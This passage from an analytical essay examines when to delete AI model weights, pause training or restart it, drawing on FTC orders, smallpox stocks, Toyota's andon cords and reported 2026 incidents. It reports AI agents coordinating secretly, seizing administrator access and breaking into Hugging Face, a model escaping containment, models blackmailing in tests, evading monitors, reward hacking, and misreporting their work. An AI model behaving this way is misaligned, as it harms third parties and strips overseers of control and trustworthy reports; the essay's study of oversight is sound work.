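Anthropic's announcement includes no evidence that promising to keep the weights makes this behaviour less likely. A 2025 experiment by Francesca Gomez suggests that a hearing might help more. She gave ten models an outside channel for reporting concerns, with a guaranteed pause and an independent review, and blackmail fell from about 39% of runs to about 1%. On that evidence, a waiting period before deletion could make a model safer to handle as well as give the board time to think, provided that engineers isolate the model first.

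Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retirement and record its preferences, but did not promise to act on them. In a trial run, Claude Sonnet 3.6 gave mostly neutral answers about its own retirement and asked for better support for users who had grown attached to particular models. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that several people who had talked with the model at length doubted that the neutral answers were typical, and some of them wanted outside interviewers. He doubts that the behavior they saw was any more authentic, since a model adapts to whoever is asking.

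Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process, on January 5, 2026. It told its interviewers that it was "at peace" with retirement and wanted to keep sharing its reflections. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company kept the model available to all paying users of its website and to programmers on request, and gave it a newsletter to publish weekly essays for at least three months. Anthropic reviews the essays before posting them but does not edit them.

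This went smoothly, but it hardly tested withdrawal, let alone deletion, because anyone who pays can still use the model. Anthropic has not promised to keep later models available in the same way, because the cost of keeping models online rises roughly in proportion to how many there are.

Other companies have said much less. In November 2025, Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic's steps went further than any he had seen from another AI lab. In April 2025, Sam Altman had posted that OpenAI would keep GPT-4's weights on a special hard drive for historians, but that was an informal remark about one model. xAI has published the weights of some older Grok models, which preserves them about as securely as possible but also means that xAI can never withdraw them.

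### What OpenAI learned by withdrawing GPT-4o

OpenAI learned how attached users were to GPT-4o only after removing it. On August 7, 2025, the company launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without a transition period. Many users complained that they had lost a working tool, and others that they had lost a companion. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers, and Altman promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

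The reversal was quick because OpenAI still had the weights. Withdrawing a model, like disabling an encryption key, reveals which people and programs depend on it while it can still be restored. If OpenAI had deleted GPT-4o on the day it launched GPT-5, it would have heard the same complaints but could not have brought the model back.

But complaints are an unreliable measure of a model's worth. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, considers the attachment to GPT-4o misguided because the model flattered its users. That August, the parents of a teenager who had killed himself sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged him. The users who protested most may have been among those the model was harming.

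OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, after announcing the date on January 29. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day, but that could have been several hundred thousand people. Some of them objected that OpenAI had promised plenty of notice and given only two weeks. Most users had been able to move to other models in the six months between the two withdrawals. A longer notice period in August might have achieved the same with less distress.

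### Models destroyed by order

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, orders companies to delete models to stop the companies from profiting from data they should not have had, whether or not the models are dangerous. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* traces the practice to a 2019 order against the political data firm Cambridge Analytica, which covered algorithms derived from Facebook users' data. The law firm Mintz (2024) counts four settlements with similar terms by January 2024. They involved the photo storage company Everalbum, the diet company WW and its children's app Kurbo, the education company Edmodo and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid.

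The Everalbum case shows how much review comes before a model is deleted. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users of its Ever app about facial recognition. In January 2021, the commissioners voted 5–0 to accept a settlement, and the FTC invited public comments until February 24 before making a final decision. The law firm Weil notes that only three comments were published. In its reply to one of them, from the World Privacy Forum, the FTC said it had considered all the comments and was issuing the order unchanged.

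Under the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, Everalbum had 90 days to destroy every model it had developed even partly from the facial data of Ever's users. It had to confirm the destruction in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The company could keep anything that a government agency asked for or that a court needed as evidence, but it had to describe what it was keeping and destroy it once the obligation to keep it ended.

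The 90 days are a deadline, not a waiting period, so Everalbum could have deleted the models on the first day. It had also agreed to comply from the date it signed, before the public had seen the agreement, and had given up its right to challenge the order in court. The process does include a second decision, but the same commissioners make it with little new information. The requirement that Everalbum agree to the settlement is probably the better safeguard, because the company knew what the models were worth.

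The evidence that Everalbum, now called Paravision, destroyed its algorithms is the company's own word. Paravision wrote in its compliance report that it had sent the FTC its statements on time. Mintz treats the report as showing that FTC orders have led to the destruction of algorithms. Mintz is probably right, because lying would have been a crime and the FTC can interview staff and demand records, but nobody outside the company appears to have checked its disks.

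Paravision also reported that none of the technology it was selling had used the Ever data, so deletion did not end its business. The same remedy would cost far more for a leading language model trained on much of the internet, because removing one source of data could mean retraining the whole model.

Some of the orders require the deletion of models that aren't known to exist. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) notes that the FTC never alleged that Kurbo had trained a model on children's data, yet the settlement required the destruction of any such model. This does no harm if no such model exists. But once deletion becomes a standard clause, regulators may include it without asking whether a milder remedy would be enough.

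Orders can also extend to a company's partners. Rite Aid had to delete biometric data, dismantle the AI tools built on them, and tell other companies to delete their copies (Locke Lord, 2024). In 2014, the dating site OkCupid gave about three million users' photos to Clarifai, a facial recognition company. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reports that Clarifai certified in April 2026, after the FTC settled with OkCupid, that it had deleted the photos, and told a congresswoman's office that it had deleted the models too. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. The models could have been copied during the twelve years after Clarifai received the photos.

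Under American copyright law, a judge may impound infringing copies at any time while a case is pending, but may order their destruction only as part of a final judgment. When The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, it asked for the destruction of OpenAI models trained on its articles. If a court granted that request, both sides would already have had a full chance to argue about it.

### The last smallpox virus

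The World Health Organization (WHO) has been putting off the irreversible destruction of the last declared stocks of smallpox virus since the 1990s. The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in October 1977. In 1978, a medical photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, England, caught the disease and died. The WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980 and persuaded laboratories to destroy their samples or hand them over. By the mid-1980s, only two declared collections remained, one in Atlanta and one in Moscow. The Moscow collection was later moved to Siberia.

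In 1986, a WHO committee recommended destroying both collections of smallpox virus. In 1990, it agreed to wait until scientists had sequenced the virus's genome, and the first deadline for destroying the collections followed.

| Deadline for destruction | Set by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 1993 | WHO expert committee, 1990 | Passed while scientists argued over whether they still needed the virus |
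| June 30, 1995 | The same committee, 1994 | The WHO's Executive Board put it off in January 1995 |
| June 30, 1999 | World Health Assembly, 1996 | The Assembly allowed research to continue until 2002 at the latest |
| 2002 | World Health Assembly, 1999 | The Assembly extended the research and set no new date |

The Assembly, in which all WHO members vote, discussed the question several more times, including in 2011 and 2014, but did not set another date. Both laboratories still held the virus more than 40 years after eradication.

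Supporters of destruction, including Donald Henderson, who led the eradication campaign, feared an accident or a theft. Most people alive have never had the vaccine, so an escape could kill a huge number of people. They also argued that once the official collections were gone, anyone caught with the virus would have no excuse. Scientists would still have the genome sequence and harmless fragments of its DNA to study.

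Those who wanted to keep the virus doubted that the two collections were the only ones. They argued that if someone else might have the virus, researchers needed live samples to test drugs and vaccines. A defector from the Soviet weapons programme had described large-scale production of smallpox for use in war, and this account helped turn the US government against destruction in 1999.

The delay gave scientists time to sequence dozens of strains and improve diagnostic tests. American regulators also approved two smallpox drugs, tecovirimat in 2018 and brincidofovir in 2021. Researchers tested both against live smallpox virus in the laboratory, but the regulators relied on animal studies of related viruses, so it is hard to know how much would have been lost without the collections. Nobody is known to have caught smallpox from either collection since the first deadline. That is reassuring,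 but it does not show that the risk was small.

Later discoveries weakened the case for destroying the smallpox samples. In 2014, staff at the US National Institutes of Health found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s in a storeroom, and some of the virus was still alive. In 2018, Canadian scientists reported that they had rebuilt horsepox, a related virus, from DNA ordered by mail. Since the smallpox genome is public, destroying the samples would no longer guarantee that the virus was gone. Similarly, a company that deletes a model but keeps the training data and code can build something close to it again.

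How the WHO set its deadlines also helps explain why it missed them. Its 1996 resolution called for destroying the virus in June 1999, but only after the Assembly had voted again, so the virus survived whenever members could not agree. An AI company that requires a second vote before deleting a model should expect to keep the model whenever voters can't agree, which is dangerous unless the vault is secure.

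The comparison with smallpox has limits. A thief has to carry a virus out of a building but can steal model weights over a network without anyone noticing. A stolen model's advantage over public ones will also probably shrink over time, whereas smallpox has not become less dangerous with age.

### Objections to keeping weights

In *On model weight preservation*, Häggström objects to Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights, mainly because a developer may discover too late how dangerous its model is. People were still finding new abilities in GPT-4 months after its release, and a capable model might hide some of its abilities during testing. Häggström imagines a model already in use that turns out to be extremely good at building biological weapons or improving itself. Keeping its weights could then be reckless, because outsiders might steal them or an AI system might smuggle them out.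 He concludes that Anthropic should not have made the promise.

The published promise has no exception for such a case. It is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's safety policy at the time, which called for deleting weights that it could not adequately protect. Meditations on Digital Minds finds Häggström's objection fairly compelling and recommends a promise with safety exceptions. It acknowledges that an absolute promise might help a company make deals with AI systems, but argues that nobody would believe it. A reader of Häggström's essay suggested another compromise, in which the company keeps a dangerous model offline for researchers to study and sets a date for permanent deletion.

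Häggström also rejects keeping weights as a way to discourage bad behaviour. He argues that if a company has to arrange its policies to avoid provoking an AI system, it should never have deployed that system. He may be right about what companies should have done, but they have already deployed models that behave badly in tests. Mowshowitz had already given a broader reason for keeping weights. He argued that future models will learn from their training data how developers treated earlier ones, so it makes sense to build a record of cooperation.

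The moral argument for preservation is the least settled. The software developer Simon Willison supports archiving models but calls the idea that they have morally relevant preferences about retirement "bizarre science fiction". Meditations on Digital Minds takes the possibility seriously but doubts that storing the weights would help. If a human's DNA survived and scientists grew a new person from it, the original person would still be dead. Similarly, if what matters morally is one conversation, or one machine running the model, storing the weights may not save it.

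This also weakens the safety argument, because a model that reasoned the same way would find little comfort in the promise. The essay suggests asking models what they want. In its author's conversations with them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 said they would rather have their weights modified than preserved exactly. Such answers are weak evidence, because they vary with the wording of the question and the setting.

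Mowshowitz objects that the promise lasts only as long as Anthropic does. He suggests arranging for someone else to take over the weights if the company fails. Some enthusiasts would go further and have Anthropic publish the weights. This would preserve the models if Anthropic went bankrupt, but it would also give away trade secrets and let anyone alter or misuse the models.

### When to delete at once

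Let V be the value of keeping the weights, including what researchers could learn from them, and s the chance that the quarantine fails before the next review. Let H be the harm that an escape would do beyond what public models already make possible, and c the chance that deletion really reaches every copy. Deletion is then better than quarantine if

c · s · H > V

Suppose V is $200 million and c is 0.9. If the vault is secure and s is one in a thousand, deletion is worthwhile only if an escape would cause more than about $220 billion of extra harm. If an intruder is already inside the network and s is 20%, the threshold falls to about $1.1 billion. If thieves already have a copy, c is zero and no amount of possible harm justifies deletion.

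Even when an intruder is inside the system, a reversible step may work faster than deletion. Copying a one-terabyte file over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes more than two hours. Engineers who notice in time can cut the connection and restore it the next day. They can also destroy the encryption keys at the threatened site if a sealed copy exists somewhere the intruder cannot reach. At that site, this has the same effect as immediate deletion, but the company keeps its model.

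Deleting every copy at once makes sense when those steps are unavailable or untrustworthy. For example, armed men might be about to seize the only data centre that holds the weights. Or the model itself might be the threat. The agents in OpenAI's incident obtained administrator access to an internal cluster and reached stored credentials. If a model can access the systems that guard its own weights, its developer has little reason to trust a quarantine on those systems.

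A slower emergency arises when a company is about to lose control of the vault, for example because it is going bankrupt and its creditors want to sell the weights. The board may have weeks, long enough to look for a trustworthy custodian and hold a second vote. If it finds no custodian, it should delete the model while it still has the authority.

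## Halting training or release inside a company

Judging by the earlier arithmetic, a halt, unlike a deletion, seems rarely worth delaying. OpenAI and Anthropic both halted training or testing in 2026, and their published accounts show where the mistakes happened.

### Eight weeks at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet and prevent them from contacting each other. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff saw signs of trouble almost eight weeks before they shut the tests down.

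| Date | What staff knew | What they did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Training and testing continued | More agents found the message board |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents in a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop | Heavy use by the agents crashed an internal service on July 4 |
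| July 5–7 | Responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the service | They opened an incident, rebuilt the service, blocked the known route and restarted the tests | Agents were back on the internet by July 8 and broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13 |
| July 17 | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected | OpenAI did not connect the break-in with its agents until July 20 |
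| July 19–25 | A new alert led responders to the agents | They stopped the running tests, then blocked that test everywhere, then shut down all work on the main model involved | OpenAI quarantined the model's weights |

OpenAI stopped the tests on July 19, six days after the break-in ended. METR (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and that 700 of them later took part in the attack.

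The alert of June 27 was probably the best chance to prevent the attack. Stopping a test costs little, since no customer depends on it. If an unnecessary stop costs C and a necessary one prevents harm of H, stopping is better whenever the chance of real danger is above

C / (C + H)

If stopping a test loses one day of work and a break-in does as much harm as losing 100 days, staff should stop the test when they think the chance of real danger is above about 1%. They had already confirmed that agents were communicating in a way nobody had authorised, so the chance was surely higher than that.

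The choice looks easier in hindsight than it was. OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless, and if on-call staff had stopped a test for every anomaly, they might soon have halted all testing. OpenAI's own accounts differ slightly. The technical report says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while OpenAI's summary, published the same day, says they "should have".

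The restart on July 7 is harder to defend. The security team had treated the problem as a software break-in and repaired the software. But the agents still had the same habits and reasons to look for a way out, and they found another within about a day. The leaders handling the incident either did not know about the message board or did not see what it meant, although the team that had noticed it in May and the June 27 responders could have told them.

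A longer wait before restarting would have helped only if somebody had used it to ask those people. OpenAI needed a condition for restarting, such as explaining why the agents had taken over the service and testing whether they would try again.

Staff passed on a warning too slowly and resumed the tests too quickly, which is the opposite of a panicked halt. A compulsory delay or a second vote before stopping the tests would have given the agents more time. A second approval before restarting the tests might have prevented the attack, if the second approver had spoken to the right colleagues.

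### Thirty minutes to clear an alarm

After the incident, OpenAI extended its monitoring to far more of its training and testing. Automated monitors examine what agents do and, where possible, their chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works). OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

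An earlier alert alone might not have helped, because staff had dismissed the one on June 27. OpenAI therefore also changed what happens after an alert. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure for the most severe alerts, such as those for a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

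OpenAI's rule reverses the ordinary cooling-off period, which protects the existing situation from a hasty decision. Under the rule, the existing situation ends after half an hour unless somebody justifies continuing it, so uncertainty leads to a stop. On June 27, by contrast, the test continued because nobody had made a strong enough case for stopping it.

To see what the default changes, suppose that 10 of every 100 severe alerts are real. Within 30 minutes, staff can correctly identify 60% of the false alarms and 40% of the real dangers, but they cannot settle the rest.

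| Rule | Real dangers still running after 30 minutes | False alarms that interrupt work |
|---|---|---|
| Stop only if staff confirm the danger | 6 of 10 | None of 90 |
| Stop unless staff clear the alarm | None of 10 | 36 of 90 |
| Stop at once, and restart if staff clear the alarm | None of 10 | All 90, but 54 of them for only half an hour |

Making a stop the default prevents six missed dangers but causes 36 unnecessary interruptions. This default is worthwhile if a missed danger does more than six times as much harm as an unnecessary interruption, which seems likely for agents that can break into other companies.

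Stopping at once would lose 45 more hours of harmless work for every 100 alerts and prevent five hours of dangerous activity. Stopping at once is therefore better if an hour of dangerous activity does more than nine times as much harm as an hour of lost work. The agents needed days to get into Hugging Face, so a half-hour wait would have been short enough in July, but it may be far too long for an agent that already has a stolen password.

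The half hour also doesn't start until an alert is issued, which OpenAI aims to do within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting the activity. An agent could therefore keep going for about an hour even if everyone follows the rule.

Anthropic uses a quicker and narrower stop in its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that checks for agents trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. It blocks the action, ends that task and alerts a person. Because a false alarm ends a single task instead of a whole training run, the company can tolerate many more false alarms.

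The weakest part of the 30-minute rule may be the judgment that an alarm is false. People who want a run to continue have a reason to find the evidence of a false alarm conclusive, and one of the three teams that OpenAI pages is the research team. Anthropic had a similar problem in training, where human reviewers sometimes dismissed monitors' flags on defective tasks as false alarms, and the tasks stayed in use too long. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. OpenAI could require whoever dismisses an alarm to write down why, and have someone outside the three teams check a sample of the reasons each month.

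OpenAI has also promised clearer rules on who may stop a run, isolate a system or approve a restart. Paged responders can already end the experiment. The company's August documents do not name who can approve a restart, although restarting was at least as big a mistake as failing to stop.

In the long run, OpenAI wants severe problems to trigger a fully automatic shutdown. In the meantime, it has been working on a system that ends a test if the people paged do not respond quickly. Such a system needs a careful definition of a response, because if pressing "acknowledge" cancels the automatic shutdown, a person who acknowledges the alert and then gets stuck has switched off the safeguard.

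### The shutdown that failed

The new procedure was tested in a real incident on September 20, when an internal research model found a gap in the controls on its training environment and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

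The monitors worked well compared with the summer, when OpenAI needed weeks to understand what its agents were doing. The stop still came about two hours later than the 30-minute rule allows. A person had seen the alert and could have ended the run, so either they took a long time to judge it or they assumed that the software had already dealt with it. The second possibility would be the shirking that Sagan feared among nuclear guards, except that the person relied on software instead of colleagues. Regular drills in which the automatic shutdown is made to fail would show whether staff check that a run has stopped.

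### How the later halts worked

OpenAI and Anthropic halted several kinds of work between July and September. Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat if cheating earns the reward, and both companies suspect this contributed to their incidents.

| Halt | What stopped | Condition for resuming | Known cost |
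|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Stronger isolation, simulated attacks on the research systems and wider monitoring | Two weeks of that training |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Evidence of good behaviour from smaller runs | Still on hold on August 26 |
| Anthropic, summer | Hacking tests of unreleased models | The new classifier, better isolation and new rules for outside testers | A brief pause for internal tests, longer for external ones |
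| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks | A version of the classifier adapted to training, or a manual review | Several weeks, with some tasks still paused on August 31 |
| OpenAI, September | Training, tests and tool use for its most capable models | Proof that the repairs work, and more simulated attacks | The escaped model's training run, which OpenAI abandoned |

Each of these halts was partial. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools on its research computers. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case what else could resume, giving priority to safety research. This priority makes sense because a company that also stops its safety research has no way to learn when it can safely restart.

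The pause in reinforcement learning had a second cause. On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, as its safety framework demanded. Sam Altman also gave a broader reason, telling the journalist Alex Heath in an interview quoted by Mowshowitz that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment" and that it was "a good time to slow down".

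The slowdown did not delay Astra for long. OpenAI released it as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after announcing the concern. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that the model had reached the critical level. By then, the company had added stricter isolation, encrypted the model's saved versions, monitored all its activity, and required it to pass a behaviour test before staff could use it.

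OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to overstep its permissions. But the model was better at controlling what its written reasoning revealed, and it sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. The 30-minute rule begins with an alert, so it cannot help if the monitors miss the problem.

Neither company has given a figure for the cost of its halts. OpenAI mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, although the figure varies widely. Monitoring is a permanent cost, and over a few months it could exceed that of a two-week pause.

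Anthropic had also interrupted its work earlier in the year. In February, it noticed that a model in training had begun writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding excessive disclaimers to win a reward meant for honesty. The company discarded three days of training and went back to a version saved before the model learned to do this. In April, it froze all changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month. Staff found problems in more than 10% of the tasks and restored those tasks only after fixing them.

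In a separate effort that spring, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped work on most new product features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its normal work, and most had done so by early summer. It is better to end a pause when conditions like these are met than on a date picked in advance. A review date is still useful, because the conditions may turn out to be pointless or impossible to meet.

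### What should count as ready

The most important condition for lifting a halt is evidence that the original problem will not return. Before restoring internal access to an earlier model that had misbehaved, OpenAI replayed some of the situations where the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor.

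A replay shows whether the company has fixed a problem it already knows about, but the agents in July found a new way out after OpenAI had closed the old one. Anthropic asks outside testers to go further by having the model try to escape from the test environment before a test begins. This should happen under close supervision, with no internet connection and ideally inside a second secure environment. If the model gets out, it should stop and report how.

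OpenAI could have done something similar on July 7 with a few supervised agents. Those agents might not have found the flaw, since hundreds of agents sharing discoveries can search far more widely than a handful. But a few days' trial would have cost much less than the investigation that followed.

Even good conditions can leave gaps. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning after strengthening its research systems, but a model still escaped in September. Five days later, the company announced a much wider halt. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites during the summer. OpenAI said it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

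A second halt in three months could mean that the first restart was premature, or that the company had become more willing to stop. There is some evidence for both. The gap in the September environment was a failure of isolation, which OpenAI had spent the summer trying to improve. But the model's contact with a chatbot was a much smaller incident than a break-in at another company.

### The release OpenAI cancelled

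On September 28, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped plans to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) explains that the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help, but worse in two ways: it was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it pushed ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside services when that might be unsafe.

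This decision was easier than halting a training run in response to an alert. OpenAI had test results to study and could compare the model with a predecessor already on sale. Nobody outside the company depended on GPT-6.1 Astra, so cancelling it could not cause the kind of distress that followed the withdrawal of GPT-4o. OpenAI also had other new products, having launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models the week before, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

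OpenAI also had a commercial reason for the cancellation, because a model that misreports its own work is a poor product. The decision would be stronger evidence that the company will put safety before profit if customers had not minded the flaw. It does show the value of testing before release, when a company can cancel a model without taking anything away from its users.

Cancelling the release left open what would happen inside the company. OpenAI planned to focus on making future models safer and expected those models to be more capable. A model can also do harm before release, as the agents had done in July.

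### Who has the power to halt

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior safety staff, assesses models and makes recommendations to the company's leaders. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board provides independent oversight. When Delaware's attorney general cleared OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, the terms gave this committee the power to demand safety measures, up to halting a model's release, even if the company's own rules would allow the release.

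A power over releases may not cover the events of July, because OpenAI never intended to release the main model involved. OpenAI says the committee oversaw the investigation afterwards. But on-call staff and incident responders decided whether to stop or restart the tests, and they did so within hours or days. A board committee can set the rules for such decisions and review them later, but it cannot make them that quickly.

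Published safety frameworks set out when a company should halt, though most of their triggers concern what a model can do. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's framework committed it to pausing development once a model reached the critical level for hacking. In practice, OpenAI paused only the Astra work that did not meet its new security requirements and continued the rest. That may have been sensible, but readers of the commitment might have expected a broader pause.

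The July agents raised a different question, because the main problem was their behaviour. OpenAI has since said it needs an approach beyond the existing framework. It plans to set severity levels for misbehaviour during training, which would determine whether staff contain a model immediately, correct it during the run or wait until the next run.

Anthropic moved away from automatic pauses when it rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes this as dialling back the language. Under the 2025 version, the chief executive and a designated safety official made the final decision on whether to proceed. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust now have to approve only in the narrow case described earlier.

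Even so, Anthropic paused training tasks for several weeks that summer. In its account, it attributed the pause to the recent incidents and did not mention the scaling policy. The pause is evidence that a company will sometimes stop without a binding promise, at least when its own models have just broken into other organisations' computers and its rivals are slowing down too. It gives little indication of whether the company would stop alone, before any public embarrassment.

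Anthropic was also reluctant to call what it was doing a halt. On August 19, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its safeguards prevented the kinds of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed its own pauses. The two statements may be compatible, since Anthropic stopped only its riskier tasks, but the first would have misled anyone who relied on it.

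Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, internal councils approve the company's response to a dangerous ability. In its own 2025 framework, Meta says it will stop developing a model that reaches the framework's critical level if it cannot reduce the risk. At both companies, as at OpenAI and Anthropic, the people who decide whether the danger is serious enough to act on work for the company or sit on a body connected to it.

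### Easy to stop, slow to restart

If the main errors in July were hesitating to stop and hurrying to restart, an obvious remedy is to let anyone on duty stop a run and require more people to approve a restart. But an engineer who knows that a slow restart will set colleagues back two weeks may watch the agents a little longer instead of stopping the run.

Toyota's assembly lines are the best-known example of making it easy to stop. A worker who notices a problem pulls a cord to call a team leader. The line keeps moving while they look, usually for less than a minute. If the leader can't resolve the problem before the car reaches the end of the work area, the line stops. This works like OpenAI's 30-minute rule on a smaller scale, since both default to stopping when people are unsure.

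Workers pull the cord often because most pulls cause almost no disruption. The leader usually fixes the problem before the line stops, and if it does stop, it can restart within minutes. Toyota also treats a pull as useful information, so workers needn't fear a reprimand.

Culture can matter as much as equipment. At a General Motors plant in Fremont, California, managers used to keep the line moving in almost all circumstances and leave defects for others to repair later. The plant closed in 1982 and reopened two years later as a joint venture with Toyota, with many of the same workers and with cords they could pull to stop the line. Its cars were soon nearly as good as those from Toyota's Japanese factories. The new managers had also changed training, teamwork and much else, so the cords don't explain all of the improvement.

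The formula used for June 27 shows how much a slow restart could discourage staff from stopping. If the harm equals 100 days' work and an unnecessary stop loses one day, staff should stop at a 1% chance of danger. If every restart takes two weeks, an unnecessary stop loses 14 days and the threshold rises to about 12%, so staff following the formula would not stop for a 10% chance of a break-in.

The company can avoid most of this by basing the speed of the restart on what the investigation finds. Suppose staff can explain 80% of false alarms within an hour and restart immediately, while the other 20% still lead to two-week stops. The average unnecessary stop then lasts about 2.8 days, and the threshold falls to just under 3%.

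A quick restart should require an explanation of the alert, such as a faulty monitor or an authorised experiment that somebody forgot to register. A lack of further alerts is not enough, because agents that have found a new route may no longer set off the old alarm. If the alert was real or nobody can explain it, the run should stay stopped until somebody outside the team approves the repair. Under that rule, the July 7 restart would have needed approval from a person with no stake in the test results.

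The arithmetic assumes that staff weigh the consequences as the company would, but the person who orders a stop may take the blame if it was unnecessary, while the harm from a missed danger falls on everyone. A manager can make staff more willing to stop by not counting the delays against a team's deadlines and by thanking people for reasonable stops that prove unnecessary. Managers can also track the number of stops. If a company's monitors raise many alerts and its staff never stop anything, the staff may be very good at spotting false alarms or may be afraid to act.

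Toyota's example has limits. A team leader can see whether someone has fitted a door properly, and a defect in one car does not spread itself to the next. Nobody can inspect an AI agent's motives in the same way. Stopping a training run may also mean repeating lost work, although a company that saves the model often loses little. Frequent saves reduce that loss, much as a backup makes a deletion safer, and they allow a rollback like Anthropic's in February.

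### Should a company decide alone?

Hugging Face had no say in whether OpenAI restarted its tests, yet it suffered the consequences. This is the strongest reason for giving outsiders a role in these decisions. A company saves money and keeps its lead by continuing, while others bear much of the potential harm, so even honest managers may require too much evidence to stop and too little to resume.

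Outsiders often learn of a problem late as well. TechSpot reports that one of OpenAI's agents bypassed restrictions on an Australian government health statistics site in June, and that the authorities heard about it only in September. Hugging Face detected a break-in to its own systems and announced it four days before OpenAI recognised that its agents were involved. Prompt notice would let other organisations change passwords or disconnect systems, whatever the company decides about its training run.

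But outsiders are poorly placed to make the initial decision to stop. They cannot see the alerts as they arrive, and no regulator could hold a hearing in 30 minutes. Requiring a company to get permission to stop would cause the same kind of delay that did the damage in July. An outside check should come at the restart, when the danger is contained and there is time to examine the evidence.

The independent review by METR and Redwood Research is a useful but slow precedent. They published their findings on August 26, about five weeks after OpenAI disclosed the incident. By August 18, OpenAI was describing its two-week pause in the past tense, so the review apparently came too late to affect that restart. Reviewers could work faster if they had standing access and agreed beforehand on what to test. A company could also ask them a narrower question, such as whether the repair stops the behaviour,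 and leave the full explanation for later.

An outside reviewer needs the right to question staff and run the model, because a review based only on the company's incident summary would add little. On July 7, such a summary would have described a compromised service and a successful repair, and a reviewer might well have approved the restart.

A company that halts alone faces competitive pressure to resume early, which is another reason for outside involvement. Anthropic has called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for companies to slow down together. It says this needs both government and industry, so that each company can confirm what the others are doing.

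The US government was not offering that in September. According to Condon, President Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about the dangers of AI, but told reporters afterwards that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". The kill-switch bill, which *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) also mentions, would let officials order a halt but would not stop a company that halted on its own from restarting too soon.

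Companies that try to coordinate without a law face a legal risk. TechSpot reports that when Altman supported a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow development, their statements helped prompt an antitrust lawsuit. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, and a joint pause can look like such an agreement even if its purpose is safety. Companies can avoid much of that risk by agreeing on how to test a repaired system while each decides for itself when to stop and resume. Shared tests would make hasty restarts easier to detect, but a company that passed them could still resume while its rivals were paused.

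## Removing a company's leader

Dismissing a chief executive by mistake is usually harder to reverse than stopping a training run by mistake, because the board has to persuade that person to return after staff and investors have had time to take sides. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman without warning on November 17, 2023, and took him back within five days.

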